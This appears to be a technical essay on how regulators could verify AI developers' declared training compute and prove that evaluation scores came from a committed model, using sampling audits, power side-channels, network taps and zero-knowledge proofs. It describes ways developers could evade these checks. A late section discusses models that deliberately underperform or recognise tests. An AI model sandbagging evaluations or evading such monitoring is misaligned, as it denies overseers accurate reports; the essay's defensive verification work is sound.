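Suppose the developer that declared 8 × 10^24 operations really used 1.2 × 10^25. The log could understate a listed job, for example by giving 4.5 million chip-hours for a main training run that took 7.3 million. The developer could also have trained on chips that the log lists as idle or serving customers, or in a data center that the regulator doesn't know about.

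*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the problem in the same way. An inspector has to check that the declared work is reported accurately, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that there are no large groups of unknown chips. Checking that declared models have the required properties is a separate task, which falls to evaluations. A cheat will choose the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it. A cheat could also spread the excess across all three, so Baker and colleagues suggest making each check sensitive to violations half as large as the ones that matter overall.

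### How many checks are enough

Some of the checks below involve repeating part of the training, and repeating all of it would double the cost. Auditors therefore check a random sample. If a fraction f of the intervals in a log is false and the auditor checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a fraction f of the intervals are false, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the auditor fails only if all k checks miss. When 1% of the intervals are false, 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. The length of the log doesn't affect this probability. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a 96% chance of detection with 3,200 checks when only 0.1% of the entries are false.

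The formula assumes that the developer commits to every entry before it can learn which ones the auditor will pick. It also assumes that the auditor draws from a complete list, since the auditor can't draw an hour that is missing from the log. The developer has to answer every challenge, so a lost record must count as a failed check. Finally, checking a false entry must always reveal that it is false. If it does so only half the time, the probability for 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

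Catching a developer that has crossed a compute threshold can take far fewer checks, because the speed of the chips limits how much work it can hide in a single hour. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations has to hide a third of them to declare 8 × 10^24. If the chips ran at a steady pace and the developer reports some hours as idle, a third of its entries are false, and ten checks have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it instead underreports every hour's work by a third, all the entries are false, and one check is enough as long as the auditor's measurement can detect an error of that size.

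A failed check doesn't prove fraud. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that a mismatch could also come from a flipped bit or a fault in the auditor's software. Random checks lose much of their deterrent effect if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction. Cankaya therefore recommends that both sides first measure how often honest errors occur and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

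### Evidence that the developer doesn't control

Four kinds of independent evidence could support a committed compute figure.

| Evidence | What it measures | Link to the commitment | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours for each customer | The cloud company signs the record or fills in the log | The cloud company |
| Signed counters on chips | Operations on each chip | The counter could make and sign the commitment | The chip's design, factory and firmware |
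| Network taps | Data that enters or leaves a data center, or passes between its machines | The tap hashes the data, and the auditor later asks to check a random part | The tap, and the guards who prevent other connections |
| Power and current meters | The level and rhythm of electricity use | The auditor compares timed readings with a log that the developer can no longer change | The meter, its installation and any reference recordings |

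Billing records are the easiest to get, because cloud companies already keep them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A company that charges by the chip-hour has little reason to understate a bill, but its records would be less convincing if it had invested in the customer. A developer that owns its data centers may have no outside bills.

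A bill also leaves the number of operations very uncertain. The developer in the example used 5.8 million chip-hours. At peak speed, those hours would come to 2.2 × 10^25 operations in the number formats it declared, or 4.1 × 10^25 if all the work had used 8-bit numbers. The developer stays below 10^25 only because its chips ran at 20% to 40% of peak speed, which the bill doesn't show.

A counter on the chip could supply the missing information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can sign statements about them with a private key. Guarantee processors on many chips can combine their statements into one claim, for instance that training a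 model took less than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. If anyone tampers with the case, a separate mechanism erases the key.

A guarantee processor would come closest to solving the problem of false inputs. It could make and sign the Pedersen commitment itself, so the developer would have no chance to enter a different number. The regulator would instead have to trust the people who design and make the device and those who write its firmware, which might need updating every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain to satisfy every party that relies on it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions may have to compromise on security. Chips already in data centers would need new hardware around them or, according to Baker and colleagues, might need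 replacing.

Network taps can be added to existing data centers more easily. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting one on every line between a data center and the outside world. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator stores the traffic. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the computation to check whether it accounts for the traffic, and the auditor learns only whether the check passed.

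The device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, let each side observe what the other's equipment sends, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the auditor. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Taps at the edge of a data center would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out undetected, but they wouldn't directly prevent the training run. They also don't count operations, so the auditor has to infer the count by rerunning some of the recorded work. Someone must also guard the building to make sure no untapped line leaves it.

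In the working paper, Cankaya doubts that verifying total compute is worth much on its own. Rival states might want to ban certain uses of AI, and total compute reveals little about whether either is complying, so Cankaya calls for evidence that can identify every pass through a model. The argument is strong for such a treaty, but the EU's threshold is much simpler to check because it depends only on the total. Even there, an auditor has to know which operations belong to which model.

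### What electricity use reveals

In April 2026, Ansari noted that power readings alone couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study had measured how often such readings would raise false alarms. Several experiments have since started to address this gap.

When many chips train a model together, they calculate, exchange their results and start again about once a second. They draw less power during each exchange, so their power use rises and falls in a cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this cycle in the power supply of a whole data center. The cycle's speed varies as machines overheat or lag, so they track it with a method also used in sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm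 rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings a second.

They also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A developer hiding a run because it uses too much compute would therefore have to use about two to four times as much. These findings are promising, but the power data came from a model of a data center, and the method also detects other work with a similar rhythm.

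A probe on a single chip provides more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of an NVIDIA H200. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. They prefer an external probe to the chip's own power readings because an operator can fake those readings. The classifier did worse against one type of disguised training, although a second test restored detection to at least 98%.

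The classifier has to learn from examples of training workloads, including any disguised ones the auditor can think of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a detector only on permitted work. The operator declares which kinds of work a chip will do, the auditor records the current that each kind draws, and the detector flags anything that differs from those recordings.

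Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running a model. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

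The method depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out a permitted activity, the detector usually raises obvious false alarms. In one test without idling in the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an auditor would have noticed immediately. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording, the detector can miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would alert the auditor. In one test, this happened when training made up only about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold.

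An auditor can test for silent failure by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. This test isn't conclusive, because one corrupted detector caught ordinary training but missed disguised training. Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the reference recordings, spread them over several days and use test cases that closely resemble permitted work.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. A commercial data center also runs many more kinds of work, all of which would have to be in the reference. An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be weather modeling, and doesn't indicate how many operations that took. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't establish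 a violation.

### Proofs of training

Power readings can show that training took place, but a regulator also needs to know whether it was the run in the log. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an influential early proposal in which firmware on each AI chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random times, along with a hash that the developer couldn't alter. The developer would also keep a transcript of every run, with its settings, its training data in order, and the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would then ask which transcript accounts for a given hash.

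Shavit borrowed from an earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, to check a transcript without repeating the whole run. Inspectors would pick a few pairs of consecutive sets of saved weights, train from the earlier set on the data listed for that stretch, and check whether the result is close to the later set. They would do this on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so that the developer's secrets don't leak.

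Verifiers can only ask for a close match to the transcript because chips introduce small random differences, and this tolerance makes some cheating possible. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the original method with false transcripts. The method was also designed to settle who owned a model, not to catch a developer hiding an illegal run, who knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on faking one than the training itself cost. Shavit left finding a secure and efficient method as an open problem.

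Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every step of training and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The natural starting point is fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of a model, because most of the weights stay fixed. Another type of proof shows that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance. It takes little computation, because the work doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but it can't show how much compute the training used.

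*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify the training of very large models. Its protocol relies on Merkle trees. A Merkle tree hashes the entries of a list, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The root commits the developer to the entire list. To prove later that an entry is in the list, the developer needs to reveal only about one hash per level of the tree, or some 30 for a list of a billion entries.

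Before training starts, the developer publishes a hash and a limit on the total number of operations. The hash covers the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights, and a precise specification of one training step, which stays secret. To tie the committed plan to work on real chips, the auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.

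At every training step, the chips compute a Merkle root for each of six intermediate results in every layer of the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it would produce 756 roots per step. The developer adds these roots to a hash chain like the one used to log compute declarations.

A developer could produce these hashes for a run that never took place. The protocol therefore also includes a network anchor, which is a tap inside the data center that hashes the messages between machines. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the tap. In the weaker one, a network card with signed firmware does the hashing, which is easier to install but requires trusting the card.

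The auditor starts challenging the developer after signing the end of a stretch of the chain, which prevents the developer from changing that stretch. For each challenge, the auditor picks a random step and random values within it. The developer reloads the weights it saved for that step, repeats the calculation and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The auditor receives only this proof. The program checks that the results match the published hashes, that the arithmetic is right and that any value sent between machines matches the tap's record. It also keeps a running total of operations and checks it against the published limit.

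Sampling also limits the computation needed to check a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend checking 4,605 random values in each large matrix calculation. If 1% of the values are wrong, the formula above gives a probability of about 1 in 10^20 that all the checks miss them.

Understated compute is easier to catch than most other kinds of cheating. If the real model has wider layers than the specification allows, its weights won't fit the committed Merkle tree. If it has more layers, the intermediate results won't match. If the developer trains for more steps than it declares, the tap will count more rounds of messages than the log contains. If it trains on more data than it committed to, some of that data won't belong to the committed dataset. If it used twice the declared amount, seven random checks will reveal this with 99% probability. If it used 50% more, which would explain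 the gap between 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, twelve checks will reveal it with the same probability.

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Most of this comes from making the chips produce exactly the same bits whenever they repeat a calculation. Normally they may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The challenges would cost about $326,000 for a broad audit, or $15,000 to $25,000 if the auditor checks only compute. Earlier estimates, which assumed that every operation needed a proof, put the overhead at around 500,000 times the cost of training.

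Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and special-purpose chips to take six to ten years. Both the cost and the schedule are uncertain because nobody has tested the protocol at scale. The cost estimate for repeatable calculations comes from measurements on eight chips and a model with 7 billion parameters, but much of the rest of the cost estimate was calculated, not measured. The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights, in the number formats that chips use. Nobody has done this for a complete language model, and if it can't be done, the protocol will need a new design.

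The protocol covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their parameters at a time, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centers. In the running example, it could at best verify the main run, which accounts for 80% of the declared operations. Undetected hardware errors could also be a problem, because even one looks exactly like deliberate tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size contains 100 to 1,000 of them.

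*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a simpler scheme that has already been tested. Its software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed hash chain, and replays randomly chosen updates to check them. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that leaves the fingerprint intact must affect many weights at once, which makes it easier for a replay to catch. In runs with models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the overhead was low. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

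The main weakness of Liu and Sharma's method is that the software that signs the records runs on the developer's own machines. They disguise its code and assume that the developer can't extract or imitate it. This may be good enough for their purpose of letting researchers check each other's results. It seems too weak for a regulator, since a large AI company could hire experts to reverse-engineer the software. Like the other proofs of training, their method provides no evidence about runs on machines that never used the software.

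### Chips that nobody has declared

Shavit proposes finding hidden chips with a register that records the owner of every AI chip from the moment it leaves the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips, so governments could count the chips where they were made. Owners would report sales and losses, and inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen chips. A missing chip would count against its last registered owner.

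The sampling formula also applies to these inspections. Shavit calculates that a run of about 10^25 operations would occupy 314 H100 chips for a year at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, that is about 0.3% of them, and 771 inspections a year would have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the chips used in the run. If the inspectors have to cover 10 million chips worldwide, they need about 77,000 inspections a year. Allowing for faster future chips, Shavit estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. These figures assume that chips save copies of their weights as described above. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features and may be impossible to trace.

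Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden data centers with satellite images, financial audits and information from suppliers. They focus on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is near the bottom of that range, since 3,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would finish it in about 98 days, and newer chips would need less time. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 would need ten times as many chips to finish in the same time and would be much harder to hide.

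People may be the best source of evidence about unknown chips. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies, which could also expose false logs and undeclared training on known chips. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology and could start soon. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how willing those people are to keep quiet or lie. Technical measures also have limits, since a determined cheat could probably still get around chip counters, network taps and power meters.

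## Proving that an evaluation score came from the committed model

In its letter, the developer also claimed that its model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with chemical weapons. In one way, this claim is easier to check than the compute figure, because anyone with the model's weights can rerun the test, whereas training happened once, in a data center. The developer won't hand over the weights, so it has to run the test itself and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly.

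### The statement to prove

Let W be the weights, K the published commitment to them, and x_1 to x_1000 the questions. F is the agreed rule for running the model, including how it rounds numbers and picks each token. G is the grading rule, which gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The developer proves that it knows a W for which

Commit(W) = K,

y_i = F(W, x_i) for every question i, and

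G(y_1) + G(y_2) + … + G(y_1000) = 990.

The developer must prove that it knows such a W, not just that one exists. A 256-bit hash has about 10^77 possible values, and there are far more possible weight files, so some file that earns a perfect score almost certainly matches K. But nobody can find that file, so a developer that proves it knows a matching file must be using the one it committed to.

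*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first complete demonstration of such proofs for many types of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can send as a single message.) In the paper's simplest version, the developer publishes every answer with its own proof, and anyone can count the refusals. Outsiders can also search the answers for problems the test wasn't designed to find, such as a face recognition system working much better on white and male faces. But a rival could train a copy of the model on the answers, and the ten answers in this test that weren't refusals might explain how to make a weapon.

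Alternatively, the developer can add another proof that checks the 1,000 individual proofs, does the counting and reveals only the score. This takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the counting code. Neither version hides the model's general architecture, which many developers also want to keep secret.

### One matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. For example, if a matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) and the input is (3, 1), the outputs, again modulo 11, are 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 and 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 7.

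To check both outputs at once, the verifier picks a random number, say 4, and adds 4 times the second output to the first. This gives 9 + 28 = 37, which is 4 modulo 11. Combining the rows in the same way gives (6, 19), which is (6, 8) modulo 11. Then 6 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 26, which is also 4 modulo 11, so the check passes. If the developer had claimed outputs of 9 and 8, the combined output would have been 8 instead of 4. False outputs pass for at most one of the 11 possible random numbers, and real systems choose from a far larger range.

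The verifier can't compute (6, 8), because the weights are secret. The sum-check protocol therefore shrinks the two lists to one value each. The developer draws a line through the entries of each list. The first line, 6 + 2t, equals 6 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1, and the second, 3 − 2t, equals 3 and 1 at the same points. The product of the two lines is 7 + 5t + 7t² modulo 11, and the developer sends these three coefficients. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1, which are 7 and 8, add up to 4 modulo 11. It then picks a random t, say 3, where the formula gives 85, or 8 modulo 11. At t = 3, the first line equals 1 and the second equals 8 modulo 11, so their product is also 8, matching the formula.

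Each round halves the lists, as in Bulletproofs, so 13 rounds reduce lists of 8,192 numbers to one number each. In a zero-knowledge version, the developer masks the coefficients with random numbers so that the masked coefficients reveal nothing about the weights. The final number from the input list, here 8, becomes a claim about the previous layer's output. The verifier can follow such claims back through the model to the question, which it knows.

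The final number computed from the weights, 1 in this example, is a combination of all four entries in the matrix. The developer has to prove that the committed weights give this number, which requires a type of commitment that allows such a proof.

### Which commitment suits which number

Developers use polynomial commitments because the final number depends on every weight in the matrix. A polynomial commitment fixes a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, and the developer can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier picks. That value combines every number in the list. A Merkle tree only lets the developer open individual weights, each with about 39 hashes in a model with 400 billion weights. A plain hash doesn't help because the verifier would need the whole file to recompute it.

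Many polynomial commitments still use a Merkle tree. The developer first encodes the weights so that changing even one weight changes a large part of the encoding, then hashes the encoding in a tree. The verifier has to check only a few random positions in the encoding.

A Pedersen vector commitment could in principle do the same job, but for 400 billion weights, the generators alone would take up about 13 terabytes, and the developer would have to raise each one to a power.

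Pedersen commitments remain useful for the few numbers that come out of a test. A developer with a score of 990 could commit to it instead of revealing it, and include in its proof that the test produced that score. If the passing score is 980, the regulator divides the commitment by g^980 to get a commitment to the difference, 10, and a range proof shows that the difference isn't negative, so the model passed. Several developers could add up their scores without revealing any of them, and a regulator could keep hidden totals of how many tests each developer ran or how many tokens its models generated.

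### One non-linear step

Between matrix multiplications, a model applies functions that are not just sums and products. One of the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Proof systems handle such functions with a lookup argument. The developer and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, such as −3 and 0, or 4 and 4. For 8-bit numbers, the table has 256 rows. The developer then proves that every input-output pair in its calculation comes from the table.

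Suppose each row has a code number, and the calculation used the rows with codes 2, 5 and 2. The developer commits to these hidden codes and to how often it used each row: twice for row 2 and once for row 5. The verifier then picks a random number, say 7. The hidden codes give (7 − 2) × (7 − 5) × (7 − 2) = 50, and the table with its counts gives (7 − 2)² × (7 − 5) = 50. If the developer had replaced the last pair with an invalid one whose code was 3, the first product would have been 40. No set of counts can make an invalid pair pass, except for a few choices of the random number.

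The developer also has to prove that the model rounded correctly. Products have more digits than the numbers multiplied, so the model has to scale them down before the next layer. If it divides 37 by 8 and keeps 4, the developer proves that 37 = 8 × 4 + 5 and that the remainder, 5, lies between 0 and 7.

### Whole numbers and repeatable answers

All of these checks use whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A chip that adds in a different order can therefore get a different result. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer.

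*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences are rarely random. With unmodified software, results matched exactly when the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips, and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together) were the same. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per pass. The exception was software for some compressed models, which lets parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the chips' results to the last bit.

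This is useful for an auditor who reruns a test, but a zero-knowledge proof would have to reproduce every floating-point rounding, which takes a lot of computation. Developers can avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers and committing to the converted version. A score proved for that version is only approximate for a floating-point version, so ideally the developer would also serve the converted version to customers.

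Many tests also sample the model's tokens at random, with tokens the model scores higher more likely to be picked. To make such a test repeatable, the proof needs the random numbers as another input, and the developer shouldn't choose them.

### From digit readers to a 400-billion-parameter model

South and colleagues worked with small models, including networks that recognize handwritten digits and a GPT-2-style language model. Their language models needed a separate proof for every token, though the developer could generate the whole answer first and then produce the proofs in parallel. Two better-known systems, zkLLM (2024) and zkGPT (2025), aimed at larger models. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkLLM concentrated on particular steps of the calculation, such as the softmax function, and zkGPT covered only a single token. A 2025 preprint cited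 in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one processor core.

DeepProve combines sum-check with lookup arguments, and its proofs cover every token of an answer. Gailly and colleagues measured proving speeds of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and verification took one to four seconds. They reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

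In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. An earlier system, VerInf, had produced a proof for the same model. 孙 (2026) compares the two systems in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*.

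| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100 |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, or about 9 seconds in a batch of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

Hardware explains some of the difference, but not most of it. One reason FlashProve is fast is the design of Llama 4 Maverick. In many of its layers, each token passes through a shared sub-network and only one of 128 specialized ones, called experts. The proof therefore covers about 17 billion parameters per token instead of 400 billion. It also shows that the model picked the right expert, without revealing which one. A second reason is that FlashProve works on finished answers, so it can process a whole text at once and handle many requests together.

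FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second in batches of 24. This takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt. The ratio would be lower if the comparison also included generating the answer, because generating one token at a time uses a chip less efficiently than prefill.

Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the proofs rely on hash functions, which Anthropic says protects them against quantum computers. The team also used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. But Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. The release includes a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on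 every test proof. The software that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there shouldn't let a false score past a correct verifier, but it could leak a developer's weights, so developers have more reason than regulators to inspect that software.

### How much of an answer one proof covers

In FlashProve's main test, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only one output token, the first after the prompt. The proof shows that the committed model gave this token its highest score. This would be enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, but not for a test of refusals, because an answer that starts with "I" could continue with "can't help with that" or with "would start by buying".

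The team also tested a proof that checked every token of the answer, and 孙 reports that it took no measurably longer. This is because a model reading a finished text calculates next-token scores at every position anyway. Counting only answer tokens, the speed was 39.1 tokens a second, which implies roughly 360 answer tokens per request.

The developer in the example could therefore prove its whole test at a modest cost if its model resembled Llama 4 Maverick and every question and answer fit in the window.

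| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Once per model | 39 minutes |
| Produce the proofs | 42 batches of up to 24, at 223 seconds each | 2.6 hours on one H100 |
| Send the proofs | 1,000 × 18.78 MB | 19 GB |
| Check the proofs | 1,000 × 17 seconds on 24 threads | 4.7 hours |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the proofs would cost about $8 in GPU time. Checking a proof takes 21 seconds on a single thread, so a regulator who checked 24 proofs in parallel might finish in about 15 minutes, much faster than in the table. The table leaves out grading and the additional proof that would hide the answers. A model with ten times as many active parameters might need a day instead of 2.6 hours, which is still acceptable for a test that decides whether a company can release a product.

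Length is a much bigger obstacle than price. Models that reason before they answer often write thousands of tokens, and an agent that works on a software task for hours may read and write a million. At 110 tokens a second, proving a million tokens would take 2.5 hours, and a test with 100 such runs would occupy one H100 for ten and a half days. These times are lower bounds, because a model compares each token with the ones before it. A text 1,000 times longer has about a million times as many pairs to compare. FlashProve can't prove such a run because its limit is 1,024 tokens. The startup Attestable announced a competing system in August 2026 with a window of 16,000 tokens, according to noze, but even that would cover less than 2% of the run.

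### Checking only a sample

The developer could instead commit to all the answers in a Merkle tree, then prove only those the auditor chooses. If the model refused 970 of the 1,000 requests, the developer has to fake 20 answers to report 990. An auditor who checks 100 answers at random has about an 88% chance of finding a fake. But if the model refused 979 and the developer fakes one answer to reach the pass mark, the chance is only 10%. For short questions, sampling saves too little time to be worthwhile, since a full set of proofs takes less than three hours.

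*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) samples within a single calculation. The developer uses a Merkle tree to commit to all the intermediate values. The auditor follows a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the developer opens only the values along those paths. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are somewhat larger.

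Checking a few paths could easily miss one wrong number, but it can detect a different model because that model produces different values almost everywhere. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for an image classifier and for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They also tried several ways of forging the values, and all failed. The method is therefore promising for catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model. It may be less suitable for safety tests, where a dishonest developer could use a lightly retrained copy of the same model that refuses more often and whose values differ much less. Each check also shows the auditor some of the model's real internal values, so a developer would want to limit the number of checks.

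Anchuri and colleagues describe another protocol, in which two competing servers run the same calculation. If the servers disagree, the auditor can identify the correct output after a few rounds. But the second server also needs the weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to trust whoever runs that server.

For a long agent run, it is currently more practical to run the model in a TEE, if the regulator trusts the hardware, or to rerun parts of the test in a secure facility. The *AViD Workshop 2026* page lists this use of secure hardware alongside verifiable inference.

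### Fixing the test plan in advance

Even a complete proof covers only the runs that the developer chooses to report. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 requests with a probability of 97.5%, so it scores 975 on average, and the pass mark is 980. If the model samples its tokens at random, it has about an 18% chance of passing on a single run. A developer that runs the test ten times and proves only the best result has about an 87% chance of passing.

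A commitment to the test plan would prevent this. Before the test, the developer would post a hash of the plan in an append-only log, together with the commitment to the weights. The plan would specify the questions, the prompts, the number of attempts, the grader, the tools and the pass mark. The regulator would then supply the random numbers, so only one run could count. The regulator could also check the log for plans without a proved score and treat them as failed tests.

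If the developer knows the test questions, it can still run the test privately before it posts anything and keep training the model until it passes, perhaps by teaching it to refuse those 1,000 requests and few others. No proof can show that this didn't happen, which is one reason to keep test questions secret.

Weak prompting is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, in which developers want a low score. A model may fail at hacking because its prompt was vague, or because it had only one attempt and too few tokens to think. An auditor who has to approve the test plan can object to such choices before the test begins. But a plan that looks reasonable may still miss a prompt that would have worked, so it would be better for the auditor to write some of the prompts.

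Anthropic suggests that a provider could also prove how much work a model did, for example that it used at least a million tokens searching a piece of code without finding a flaw. At 39.1 tokens a second, proving this would take about seven hours on one H100, as long as the search consisted of many short attempts. A badly directed search could still meet this threshold.

The grader can distort the score because deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgment. If a lenient grader counts 15 evasive but useful answers as refusals, a true score of 975 becomes 990, and the proof is still valid. When the grader is itself a language model, the developer also has to commit to its weights and prove its calculations, which could double the computation. Naming the grader in the plan stops the developer from trying several and keeping the most lenient, but people still have to regrade some of the answers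 to check that the grader is accurate. The developer could open a random sample for the auditor under a confidentiality agreement and keep the rest hidden.

Evaluations of agents are harder to verify because search engines, websites and other software supply part of what the model reads. A proof of inference treats all of this as input, so it shows what the model wrote after receiving an error message, but not whether the error was real. A developer that wanted its model to fail could give it a broken tool. The plan can include a hash of the test software, and the developer can then prove in a zero-knowledge virtual machine that simple programs ran correctly. Live websites would have to sign their responses, or the auditor could run the tools itself.

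### Models that hold back, and models that change

A model may also underperform on purpose, either because its developer trained it to do so or because it has learned to recognize tests. The proof is still valid in both cases, because the committed model did give those answers. A test plan does little beyond establishing in advance that the auditor may vary the prompts or train the model further to bring out hidden skills.

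Proofs on live traffic could provide indirect evidence that a model underperformed on its test. If the same committed weights solve a problem for a customer that they failed to solve in the test, the developer can't claim that another model was responsible. If the regulator becomes suspicious a year after the test, it can demand the original weights file, and the commitment prevents the developer from substituting a model that doesn't underperform.

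Live proofs are most useful for showing that customers get the model that passed the test. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm this, and that regulators could check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. The provider doesn't have to prove every answer. South and colleagues suggest random challenges and a "predict, then prove" strategy, in which customers get their answers immediately and the proofs follow later. As with the compute log, 300 random checks would very likely expose a provider that uses a different model for 1% of its answers. FlashProve could produce those 300 proofs in about 48 minutes on one H100. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the GPU time.

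The provider must again commit to a log of its prompts and answers before the auditor picks which ones to check. Customers also need a way to check that the log includes their conversations, or the provider could leave out the ones that another model handled. Proofs that arrive later can't protect a customer who has already acted on a false answer. As long as FlashProve can prove only 1,024 tokens, a provider could also use the approved model for short conversations and a different one for long ones.

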